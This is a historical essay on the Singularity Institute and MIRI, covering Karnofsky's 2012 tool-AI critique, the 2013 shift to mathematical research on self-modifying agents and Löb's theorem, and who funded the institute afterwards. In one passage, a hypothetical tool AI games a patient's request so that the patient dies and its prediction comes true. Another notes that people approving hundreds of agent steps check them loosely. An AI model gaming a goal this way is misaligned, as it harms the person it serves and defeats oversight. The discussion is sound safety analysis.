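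Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an AGI it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He argued that complicated plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would depend entirely on a theory nobody could test first. He cited a LessWrong reader's comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice.

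Karnofsky thought tool AI was safer because people could examine its advice and experiment before giving a machine the power to act. Tool AI could also help them work out what goals an agent should have. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea and assumed that an AGI would be an agent. He argued that by encouraging people to build agents, the institute was promoting a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development.

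He also discussed the possibility that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He thought such people would be ignoring common sense about safety and would therefore be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendly AI. The right response, in his view, would be security measures to prevent them from launching their agents.

Karnofsky also had objections to the organisation itself. He mentioned the 2009 theft and how much time staff spent on rationality training and popular writing, and he saw no good evidence for their belief that they were unusually rational. He thought the institute should have some funding, but that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating. He advised people who cared about human survival to put the money in a fund for later use.

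Supporters had pointed to Thiel as an impressive endorser. Karnofsky found no public statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views, and after watching him speak at the Singularity Summit, he suspected that Thiel disagreed with them. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while the institute thought that AGI would be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suggested that Thiel might support the institute to help the Summit or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. He did not mention Tallinn in this passage, but he linked to their exchange, in which Tallinn had clearly endorsed the argument about AGI's danger.

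Some supporters argued that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. Karnofsky rejected this argument, and noted that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar did too. Tallinn's case did not depend on it, since he thought the probability of the danger was at least 10%. But he had not given a figure for how much a donation would reduce that probability.

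### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, largely accepted the criticism of its management. In comments on Karnofsky's post, he listed the changes made since September 2011, including a donor database, monthly progress reports and regular checks of the bank accounts. He wrote that many of them came from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits, and that lack of money had not been the obstacle. When he started as an intern in April 2011, the month before Tallinn vouched for the team on the telephone, he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate because what he saw from the inside "wasn't pretty".

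In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that Karnofsky's tool AI was simple only when described in English. No computer could examine every possible action, so the program would have to search selectively, as Google Maps does with routes, and its answer would depend on the search method as well as on the user's wishes. He also doubted that copying human prediction would be enough. Researchers had needed decades of mathematics and new computer programs to show that 20 moves can solve any Rubik's Cube, so a machine that outdid them would have to invent and write programs too.

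The machine's explanation to the user could also go wrong. If a chess program chooses a move by searching billions of positions, no human can check its reasoning. Programmers might therefore instruct the machine to prefer plans that people understand and predictions that prove accurate. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide. This meets the patient's request, because the disease is gone at no cost, and it also makes the machine's prediction accurate.

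He also disputed Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software works as a tool, arguing that people overlook the many programs that act without consulting them. A computer rearranges its memory without asking permission, and a car corrects a skid without waiting for the driver's approval. Most importantly, he thought that judging whether a tool was safe required the same specialists as designing a Friendly AI. He regretted that Tallinn had apparently let Karnofsky assume otherwise.

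Karnofsky responded with a more exact proposal based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan and print it. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until its advice looked safe, and only then act on that advice. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts its own sensory inputs, such as the signals from a camera, and that its programmers would not know what its internal calculations represented. They could ask it to produce a certain signal but could not specify a result in the outside world. He wanted the institute to work on the unsolved problem of how to specify such a result.

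This was a good answer to the AIXI proposal but a weaker one to tool AI in general. It showed that one design would not understand what its users wanted, but other designs might. It also supported one of Karnofsky's own points, that theorists can easily overlook a flaw in a plan they cannot test.

That July, Muehlhauser (2012) made the institute's official case in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He argued that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent because agents are more powerful. If each of seven teams independently had a 90% chance of building only tools, the chance that all seven would do so would be about 48%. This makes it hard to rely on tools alone, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky's question of why the reckless team would use the institute's theory.

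Tallinn also denied that the case for the institute depended on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they might not do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds that they would. The institute's experts would study whichever kinds of AI seemed likely, not just one design, which made their work less likely to become irrelevant. Karnofsky responded that the broader the mission, the more impressive the organisation had to be, because donors had fewer definite results to judge it by.

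### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky came to regard the danger as real by early 2015. He explained why in 2016, when he was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell and later funded the institute. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that in 2012 he had believed experts must have strong arguments against the institute and were not bothering to state them. His best guess at those arguments was the difference between tools and agents.

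After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI. Many were uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid of looking foolish, but they did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky thought made very similar arguments to the institute's, but more clearly. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention, and the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools.

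Karnofsky eventually concluded that experts were not withholding a good rebuttal, which also supports the result of Tallinn's earlier search for one.

Technical progress also changed his mind. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and Karnofsky now thought this method might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. The new methods also produced systems whose reasoning was hard to inspect, whereas he had counted on being able to inspect the reasoning of a tool. He still saw some potential in tools. He added that the institute had improved its operations, partly in response to problems he had criticised.

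### Tools and agents since then

The language models of the 2020s were at first close to Karnofsky's prediction function. A model estimates what text should come next, and the first widely used versions answered questions, while any action was up to the user. Developers trained them on human writing, which partly fits his expectation that AGI would come from imitating human thought.

By 2026 AI companies were also selling these models as agents that use websites, run programs and work for hours with little supervision. The agents use the basic method Tallinn described in 2011, in which an ordinary program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. Tallinn was right that this would be easy, and the demand for such agents shows that many reasonable people find it tempting. As he also predicted, companies use their models to write software, including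 the software for building new models.

Users can still require an agent to ask before it acts, so the same model can work as a tool for one person and an agent for another. But each request for approval takes time, and a person who approves hundreds of steps a day is unlikely to examine them all as carefully as Karnofsky had in mind.

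## The change to mathematical research in 2013

In mid-2012 Singularity University, a Californian school that taught business leaders about fast-changing technology, offered to buy the Singularity Summit. The university had been one of the eight charities at Peter Thiel's 2010 evening. According to *2013 in Review*, a series of posts by MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute entered negotiations and provisionally decided to do less public outreach if the sale went through. By the following spring it had sold the Summit, given up its name and turned to mathematical research.

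### The sale and the new name

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December 2012 that it had bought the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the domain singularity.org. It planned to expand the conference to cover the subjects it taught, such as energy, medicine and robotics. The institute would continue under another name and help produce some later Summits. The announcement did not include the price. Muehlhauser said the money would help expand the institute's technical research, and that he was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

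Most of the money went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", so it could not pay for daily operations. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser explained to supporters why the institute was turning to research. It had spent twelve years mostly on "movement-building", and he thought it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them. He called this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had taken over the training in rational thinking.

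The institute had already tried the new kind of work in November 2012, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz spent a week on a single mathematical problem at its Berkeley headquarters. The main purpose was to learn how big such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. Barasz, who worked at Google, was also one of eight donors who provided the $115,000 for that winter's matching campaign.

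On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had agreed to change its name as part of the sale, to avoid confusion with Singularity University. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They had also advised the institute to choose a very general name, because an organisation's work can change. MIRI opened its new website on 28 February.

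### The reasons for choosing mathematics

In a strategy post that April, MIRI (2013) gave its reasons in more detail. The staff had spent dozens of hours on planning and had consulted more than twenty outside advisers. The staff doubted that more publicity would achieve much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was doing more outreach on the subject, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was starting to, and both had prestige that MIRI could not match.

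Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's donors, had helped to make its outreach less necessary by co-founding the Cambridge centre. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) also lists the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded too, among the groups to which the institute was leaving outreach.

The staff could have spent the money on other kinds of research. They valued strategic research on how AI is likely to develop and what people can do about it, but very few people could do it well, and much of what they knew was not written down. Some questions about Friendly AI were philosophical, such as what people would want if they knew more, and nobody could yet state them precisely. A mathematician could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and might work on it without sharing the institute's worries about AI. The staff mentioned that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented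 on a draft of one of their results within hours.

That result came from the November workshop. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The four researchers found that such a language could come very close to doing so if its sentences had probabilities instead of being true or false.

The institute expected further workshops to cost about $5,000 each, about a twentieth of what the 2007 Summit had cost. Workshops also let the institute find out cheaply who was good at the work before hiring anyone.

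In the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser reported that 35 researchers had attended the year's five workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, but only three held university faculty posts, and almost all were under thirty. He estimated that the institute had published about as much progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in the previous twelve years combined. But he thought that, counting unpublished work too, Yudkowsky alone had achieved far more in those twelve years than all the workshops did in 2013.

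### Why Yudkowsky wanted proofs

The workshops led to a long draft paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", released in June 2013. It is about a machine that builds a successor or, equivalently, rewrites its own program. If each machine approves a successor with the same goals, the machines form a repeating pattern, like tiles on a floor.

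Yudkowsky explained why this might require mathematical proof in the post that announced the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. ("OPFAI" stands for "open problem in Friendly AI".) Suppose a machine tests each change to its program, and each change that passes still has an independent probability *e* of ruining its goals. After *n* changes, the probability that the goals have survived is

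(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is one in a thousand, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand changes. A proof does not add a new risk at each step. If the axioms are true, everything the machine correctly proves from them is true, so a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong remains 1% after any number of changes.

Yudkowsky did not expect proofs to make a machine absolutely safe. A proof can show that a new program will pursue a goal as its designers defined it, but not that the definition matches what people want. Whether it does was one of the philosophical questions the institute had put off.

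### Löb's theorem

Suppose a machine must take only safe actions. It reasons in a formal theory *T*, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and it acts only when it has proved in *T* that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a second machine that would follow the same rule but be better at finding plans.

Before it builds the second machine, the first has to prove that whatever the second does will be safe. Let □φ mean "*T* proves φ", where φ can be any statement. For every action *a*, the first machine can try to argue as follows:

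1. If the second machine does *a*, then □(*a* is safe).
2. If □(*a* is safe), then *a* is safe.

The first step follows from the second machine's design. The second step seems obvious, since the first machine already relies on *T* for its own decisions. It cannot get round this step by checking every action in advance, because it does not know what plans a more capable machine will find. It therefore needs *T* to prove

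□φ → φ,

or "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", for each statement φ that an action is safe.

The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that makes this impossible for any useful theory. It states that if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ. The proof needs three rules about provability:

- **Rule 1:** if *T* proves a statement, then *T* also proves that the statement is provable.
- **Rule 2:** *T* proves □(α → β) → (□α → □β). If "α implies β" and α are both provable, so is β.
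- **Rule 3:** *T* proves □α → □□α. If α is provable, then it is provable that α is provable.

It also needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Here ψ means "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ", so *T* proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. If *T* also proves □φ → φ, then it proves every line of this table.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
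|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Definition of ψ |
| 2 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Rules 1 and 2, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Line 2 and rule 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □□ψ | Rule 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ψ | Line 7 and the definition of ψ |
| 9 | □ψ | Rule 1, applied to line 8 |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

The first five lines show that if ψ is provable, so is φ. The assumption in line 6 allows the step from "φ is provable" to φ. This gives line 7, "if *T* proves ψ, then φ", which is what ψ means. *T* has therefore proved ψ, and φ follows.

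Let φ be the statement that some action is safe. If *T* proves □φ → φ for every action, then by Löb's theorem it proves that every action is safe, and the machine would approve even the most destructive ones. If *T* proves □φ → φ for all statements, it also proves that 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states more generally that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement.

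Everything *T* proves may be true, and people who study it from outside may have good reasons to think so. But a machine that accepts only proofs in *T* cannot use those reasons, so it cannot approve a successor as trustworthy as itself.

### Ways round the obstacle

The machine could start with a stronger theory. Let *T*₁ be *T* with □φ → φ added as an axiom for every φ, where □φ still means that φ is provable in *T*. A machine that reasons in *T*₁ can approve one that reasons in *T*, but not another that reasons in *T*₁, because Löb's theorem also applies to *T*₁. Each generation must therefore use a weaker theory than the one before. A machine that began with a hundred such additions could have a hundred generations of successors, but the last could not approve a machine that reasons in the same theory as itself.

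Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to continue the chain indefinitely, though their abstract said that these only partly solved the underlying puzzles. The mathematician Nik Weaver, who visited one of the 2013 workshops, studied the same difficulty in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). One solution he considered was to bar the second machine from acting and have it only help the first find proofs. For a machine that rewrites itself, the equivalent is to restrict which parts of its program it may change.

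The draft also left open the larger problem of how to handle probabilities. A proof in ordinary logic remains valid whatever else one learns, but real machines have to deal with probabilities, which can go up or down with new evidence. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only a very crude extension of their method to such cases, and no good method for a machine with limited computing time.

### Whether the problem was worth funding

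Yudkowsky admitted that the draft was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing a program that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description would not be enough to build Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but someone who could not give it would be too confused about chess to build a good chess program. He conceded that the analogy might not hold for self-modifying AI.

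One reader was glad that the institute was finally publishing technical research, because a year earlier it had seemed to be stalling and spending its money on *Harry Potter* fan fiction. Another objected that a self-improving AI could take many forms, and suggested the Chinese economy and a chess program that adjusts its own strategy as possible models. If there were, say, ten billion equally likely designs, this reader argued, work on one would almost certainly be irrelevant. The same reader thought the institute would do more good by teaching rationality and bringing together people who cared about the world's welfare.

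Yudkowsky replied that an exact model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can see exactly what is wrong with it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the ideal agent Yudkowsky had discussed with Holden Karnofsky in 2012, had helped him in this way. This is a good reason to start with a simplified problem, but it does not show that this problem was a better use of donations than the reader's alternatives.

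Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about the new work in October 2013. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) contains the transcript. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, or that designers had to build safety into an AI from the start. He thought more research might make it possible to add safety later. Amodei asked whether an AI would be dangerous just because it used a vision system that nobody fully understood.

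Yudkowsky was willing to use such a system as a component, as long as it did not decide how the AI changed itself. He also accepted statistical tests within their limits. If someone draws a thousand good items from a barrel, the next one is very likely to be good. But an AI that becomes superintelligent is in a new situation, so its earlier behaviour is not a sample from the same barrel.

Muehlhauser thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", combined with more specialised programs. The institute's mathematics was for people who would choose a slower and safer route. Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that its value depended on whether such people would exist and could build AGI first. The language models of the 2020s came from machine learning, and their developers test them instead of proving that each new version will keep its goals.

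Researchers have continued to study the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy lead to the same contradiction if agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid it. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note that Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The obstacle in the 2013 draft thus came partly from its simplified setting. But Armstrong had not shown that agents that reason with probabilities would preserve their goals, and the three researchers could still offer only a sketch of some basic results.

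### A change of purpose or of emphasis

The institute's insistence that its mission had not changed is weak evidence of continuity, because an organisation can keep its mission statement while changing almost everything it does. The history of the research is better evidence. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had worked on the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009, when the institute was still running the Summit. In February 2011, the staff described the problem of the 2013 draft in plain words when they asked Karnofsky about a program that rewrites itself but keeps its goal.

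Tallinn also knew about this work. In his exchange with Karnofsky that May, he said it would be very hard to rule out harmful side effects if a system could rewrite its own code. He therefore wanted a "reflectively consistent decision theory", one that a machine would have no reason to replace, and he listed it among the tools the institute was developing. The change in 2013 expanded work that he already valued.

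Outreach also continued. In 2013 the institute sent more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to schools, universities and companies, and continued to pay Yudkowsky while he wrote new chapters. When Muehlhauser asked people who had begun to donate or do research how they had first heard of the institute, they most often named this book. He saw much less benefit from talks and events about the danger of AI. About 65 people, mostly close friends of the institute, came to its relaunch in April, far fewer than the Summit used to attract.

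At the end of 2013 the institute had five full-time employees, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. Muehlhauser defended this ratio because the other four handled administration for the researchers, and he expected to hire two people from the workshops in the next few months. Still, donors were at first paying for a small office and a series of meetings rather than a large research team.

The institute's aims therefore changed mainly in emphasis. The change was larger for donors, who had previously supported a public conference as well as research. Someone who had given mainly because of the Summit would have found little of what they liked in the new plan.

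Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also disagreed somewhat about what the mathematics was for. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope that giving results to a careless AGI project thirty years later would make it safe. Muehlhauser doubted that the institute itself would build most of a Friendly AI. He wanted the research to be available when AGI came close, and hoped the mathematics would attract very intelligent people who might then think about strategy as well.

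### Whether donors or critics caused the change

There is no evidence that any donor asked for the change. The announcements and strategy posts do not name Thiel or Tallinn among those who influenced the decision, and the outside advisers are anonymous. In 2011 Tallinn preferred tools to awareness, which fits what the institute did two years later, but he may have agreed with its leaders rather than influenced them. Some smaller supporters also wanted more research. In July 2012 a commenter on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* asked how donors could know that they were not just funding movement-building. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who doubted his ability to identify good mathematical problems should probably fund CFAR instead.

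The main evidence that Karnofsky influenced the change is the timing. He published his critique in May 2012, and around the middle of that year the institute provisionally decided to reduce its outreach. Muehlhauser had read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct or had not been clearly answered in the institute's writing. Karnofsky had also asked for impressive achievements that outsiders could judge, and published mathematics can meet that request.

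But the institute had begun to plan before the critique. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled spending over a hundred hours as an intern in 2011 working with colleagues on the institute's first strategic plan. That plan already included a summer programme for young mathematicians and the hiring of researchers.

Karnofsky had argued that a theory of Friendly AI would probably be useless or even harmful, but the institute responded by doing more work on one. He opened the meeting in October 2013 by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that the institute had a bad strategy. His criticism may have made the staff more eager to produce results that outsiders respected, but it did not persuade them to work on what he recommended.

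Singularity University's offer to buy the Summit is the best-documented influence on the timing. Muehlhauser wrote in his review of 2013 that the institute would have kept running the Summit if the university had not bought it.

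## Which donors stayed after 2013

Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the first year of the institute's mathematical research. The institute received Thiel's last recorded gift in 2014. Tallinn kept giving, first directly and then mostly through a fund, but by 2021 newer donors had given far more than either of them.

### The two matches of 2013

In the summer of 2013, a few months after publishing its new strategy, the former Singularity Institute ran a fundraising campaign with $200,000 in matching funds. Tallinn, Loren Merritt, a developer of video software, Alexei Andreev, and Richard Schwall, who had also backed the 2011 match, provided the money. The institute said in its appeal that it would recruit mathematicians for a Friendly AI research team.

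Thiel offered a match of up to $250,000 that winter, open until 15 January 2014. He would give one dollar for each ordinary dollar, but three for each dollar from a "new large donor". This meant someone who had given less than $5,000 in total to the Singularity Institute or MIRI and who now gave or pledged at least that much. If ordinary gifts came to *x* and gifts from new large donors to *y*, Thiel would pay

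min(*x* + 3*y*, $250,000).

A new donor who gave $4,000 would bring in $4,000 from Thiel, but one who gave $5,000 would bring in $15,000. A gift of $2,500 also qualified for the $15,000 if the donor's employer doubled it, so the institute could receive $20,000 in total. In 2010 Thiel had rewarded the institute for finding many modest donors, but now he was rewarding it for finding people who could give thousands.

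MIRI did not expect donors to use up the $250,000 unless many of them qualified for the triple match. On 26 December it announced that they had used it all three weeks early. Together, the matched gifts and Thiel's money must have totaled between $333,000, if every matched dollar came from a new large donor, and $500,000, if none did.

The appeal listed research workshops and hiring researchers among the uses for the money. Thiel was therefore still supporting the institute a year after it sold the Singularity Summit, and was helping to pay for the mathematical research that had replaced the summit.

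### The Thiel Foundation's last gift

The Thiel Foundation's *Form 990-PF* (2015), its tax return for 2014, lists a general grant of $250,000 to MIRI. This is the latest gift to MIRI from Thiel or his foundation with a dated record. It made up about 3% of the foundation's grants that year. The SENS Foundation received $600,000, and the Seasteading Institute about $217,000.

The grant may have been Thiel's payment for the winter match. It exactly equaled the match's limit, and donors had completed the match only five days before the new year. The return lists grants by payment date, so a grant promised in December 2013 that the foundation paid in January would appear under 2014. If so, Thiel made his last known commitment to the institute in 2013.

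Some accounts give a later date for the end of Thiel's funding. Timelines states that Thiel and his foundation were important funders of MIRI until 2015, and its *Timeline of AI safety* says 2015 was apparently the last year he gave to anyone in the field.

MIRI's own list contradicts the later date. In November 2021, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed the Thiel Foundation as a "past" donor, and counted as "recent" anyone who had given at least $500 in 2015 or later. If the staff sorted the list correctly, the foundation gave MIRI less than $500 from 2015 onwards. The later date may come from the foundation's 2014 return, which it filed in November 2015. Thiel could also have given money personally, but no source mentions this. The last gift was therefore most likely the $250,000 paid in 2014.

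The foundation still had money. It spent more than $9 million on charitable work in each of the next three years, including the cost of running its own programmes, according to ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation*. From 2015 to 2024 it spent about $73 million, roughly 45 times its total donations to MIRI.

### The early backers on MIRI's lists

The table compares the 2021 list with MIRI's *Top Contributors* as it stood on 30 April 2026. The amounts are lifetime totals.

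| Donor | November 2021 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 | $546,000 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | $1,627,000 | None |
| Edwin Evans | $564,197 | $639,196 | $74,999 |
| Richard Schwall | $473,730 | $573,730 | $100,000 |
| Brian Cartmell | $146,700 | $146,700 | None |
| Rob Zahra | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown |
| Luke Nosek | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown |

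Evans and Schwall were the most persistent of the smaller backers. Both gave again in the December 2025 campaign, fifteen years after the match Evans shared with Tallinn.

In 2021, MIRI already counted Cartmell, one of its large donors in 2007, as a past donor. Under MIRI's rule, this meant that he too had given less than $500 since the start of 2015.

It is harder to tell whether Zahra and Nosek stayed. Both had backed the 2011 match, and Nosek had co-founded PayPal with Thiel. MIRI's donor list includes only people who have given at least $5,000 and want recognition. Zahra's $123,000 in 2007 was well above that minimum, so his absence from the list doesn't show whether he gave more later. Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for the institute's first years, are also missing.

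The totals also include "matching funds leveraged", a phrase MIRI does not define. It probably means money that somebody else gave because of the donor's gift. If an employee gives $5,000 and the employer matches it, the list may credit the employee with $10,000. If MIRI treated its own matching campaigns the same way, Thiel's $250,000 could appear both in his foundation's total and in the totals of the people whose gifts he matched, so adding up the list would count some money twice.

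MIRI has evidently revised some of the figures, since one donor's lifetime total fell by more than $8,000 between the two lists. Small differences between donors therefore mean little.

### How much Tallinn gave directly

By 2018 Tallinn had given the institute more than $600,000 and the Thiel Foundation had given $1.6 million, according to Popular Science. MIRI's donor lists confirm the foundation's figure. Tallinn's listed total was $1,085,447 in November 2021 and $1,631,447 in April 2026, when it was $4,447 more than the foundation's.

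MIRI still ranked the Thiel Foundation above Tallinn in its 2024 list of donors who had given at least $500,000, but reversed their order in the 2026 version. The gap between them is smaller than the correction to the other donor's total, so the two are best treated as equal.

The growth in Tallinn's total is a misleading guide to when he gave. Timelines records two grants from him in 2020, $280,000 in May and $543,000 in November. Together with the $600,000 he had given by 2018, these should have brought his total to at least $1,423,000 once paid. MIRI's total for him in November 2021 was about $338,000 lower.

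MIRI had most likely not yet added the $543,000 grant. Tallinn's total rose by $546,000 between the two lists, only $3,000 more than the grant. If the grant explains that rise, he gave almost nothing under his own name from late 2021 to April 2026, although the lists appear to show half a million dollars in gifts. His later support went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Equal lifetime totals also don't show how much each man's money mattered when he gave it. Thiel's $250,000 was more than a quarter of the institute's revenue in 2010. Tallinn's two grants in 2020 totaled $823,000, but Open Philanthropy had promised the institute $7.7 million that February.

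### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supports organisations that work on the long-term survival of humanity. Tallinn supplies much of its money, but other people recommend where it should go. For example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn had invited him to join a new SFF programme and was providing $200,000 for him to distribute to charities as he saw fit.

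A grant from SFF is weaker evidence of Tallinn's opinion than a donation he makes directly, because he chooses the people who judge the applicants and may not have a view about each charity. The sums are also much larger than his early gifts. Timelines estimates that his grants to all recipients, mostly through SFF, reached $15–20 million in 2021, largely because the cryptocurrency Ethereum had risen in price.

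MIRI lists $3,372,000 from SFF by April 2026. Adding Tallinn's own $1,631,447 gives about $5.0 million. He gave at most this much under these two headings, because SFF also distributes money from other donors, such as Jed McCaleb, who developed the payment networks Ripple and Stellar, and Tallinn's own total may include matching funds. The same grant can also appear under both names, because he made his 2020 gifts through SFF's recommendation process.

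The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* is an example of this last problem. It credits SFF with giving MIRI nearly $900,000 by July 2022. SFF's process produced four grants to MIRI in 2020: $20,000 from the fund itself, $40,000 from McCaleb and two from Tallinn totaling $823,000. They add up to $883,000, so the entry probably counts Tallinn's gifts as the fund's. If MIRI's figure for SFF also includes his $823,000, the combined total falls to about $4.2 million.

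Tallinn may also have given money that appears under neither name. He funded the grants made by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that helps researchers in the field, until SFF took over the grantmaking in 2019. MIRI lists $1,101,000 from BERI. Including all of it would raise the upper bound to about $6.1 million.

He therefore probably gave between $1.6 million and $6.1 million. The lower figure equals what Thiel gave, and the upper figure is nearly four times as much.

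### Why Tallinn kept giving

Tallinn had always funded other groups besides MIRI. In 2018 he told Popular Science that he was spreading his money among eleven organisations with different approaches to AI safety, in the hope that one of them would work. Some of the researchers he funded wanted to confine an AI or restrict it to answering questions. Others were trying to build an off switch, or to teach machines human values by example. He had given more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and almost $200,000 to the Cambridge centre he co-founded, both less than he had given MIRI.

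This strategy fits the view he gave donors in 2010, that humanity has only one chance to get the arrival of superhuman AI right. People can still prepare several methods for that one occasion. If each of eleven methods had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43,

or 43%. A donor who reasons like this can support an organisation whose approach will probably fail.

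The calculation is too optimistic if the methods are likely to fail for the same reason. For example, if AGI arrived before any of them was ready, eleven methods would be no better than one. The calculation also assumes that each group can do useful work with its share of the money. But it explains why Tallinn did not need to be convinced by MIRI's mathematics to pay for some of it.

He does not appear to have published an opinion of that mathematics. The closest evidence is the interest in decision theory he expressed to Holden Karnofsky in 2011. Two years later he helped fund the summer match, which suggests that he at least did not object to the new direction.

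Tallinn also stayed in contact with the institute's staff. In a series of discussions about AI risk that MIRI published in late 2021, he joined Karnofsky and several researchers from other organisations. He had originally given money because of the danger from AI, a reason that did not depend on the success of any particular line of research.

### The donors who replaced them

McCaleb gave the institute $500,000 in XRP, Ripple's currency, around January 2014. This was twice as much as Thiel's last grant, which arrived the same year. Many of the institute's later large gifts also came from people who had made money in cryptocurrency.

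Losing Thiel did not visibly harm the institute's fundraising. Its summer 2015 campaign, the largest it had run until then, raised $631,957 from 263 people. Soares (2015), who had just become executive director, explained that there was no matching fund because the large donors who would normally have provided one were giving directly. Small donors therefore did not have to wonder whether the large donors would have given anyway.

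The largest institutional donor was Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to lead and which Luke Muehlhauser joined after leaving MIRI in 2015. Unlike Tallinn, Open Philanthropy examined the mathematics in detail and published its doubts. It arranged a review of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research.

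A year later Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* explains that Open Philanthropy had given less in 2016 because it was not convinced by MIRI's approach and had found the quality of the work hard to judge. According to Timelines, it gave more in 2017 because a machine-learning researcher it rated highly had written a very positive review of "Logical Induction", a 2016 paper from MIRI. Open Philanthropy was also funding more groups in the field by then, so a grant to MIRI looked less like a special endorsement.

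Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2,652,500. A two-year grant of $7,703,750 followed in February 2020. About $1.46 million of it came from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

These four grants add up to $14.6 million, about 99% of what MIRI credited to Open Philanthropy in November 2021. By April 2026 the credited total had grown by less than $1.2 million, to $15,925,143, in more than four years. MIRI therefore relied heavily on Open Philanthropy mainly from 2016 to about 2022.

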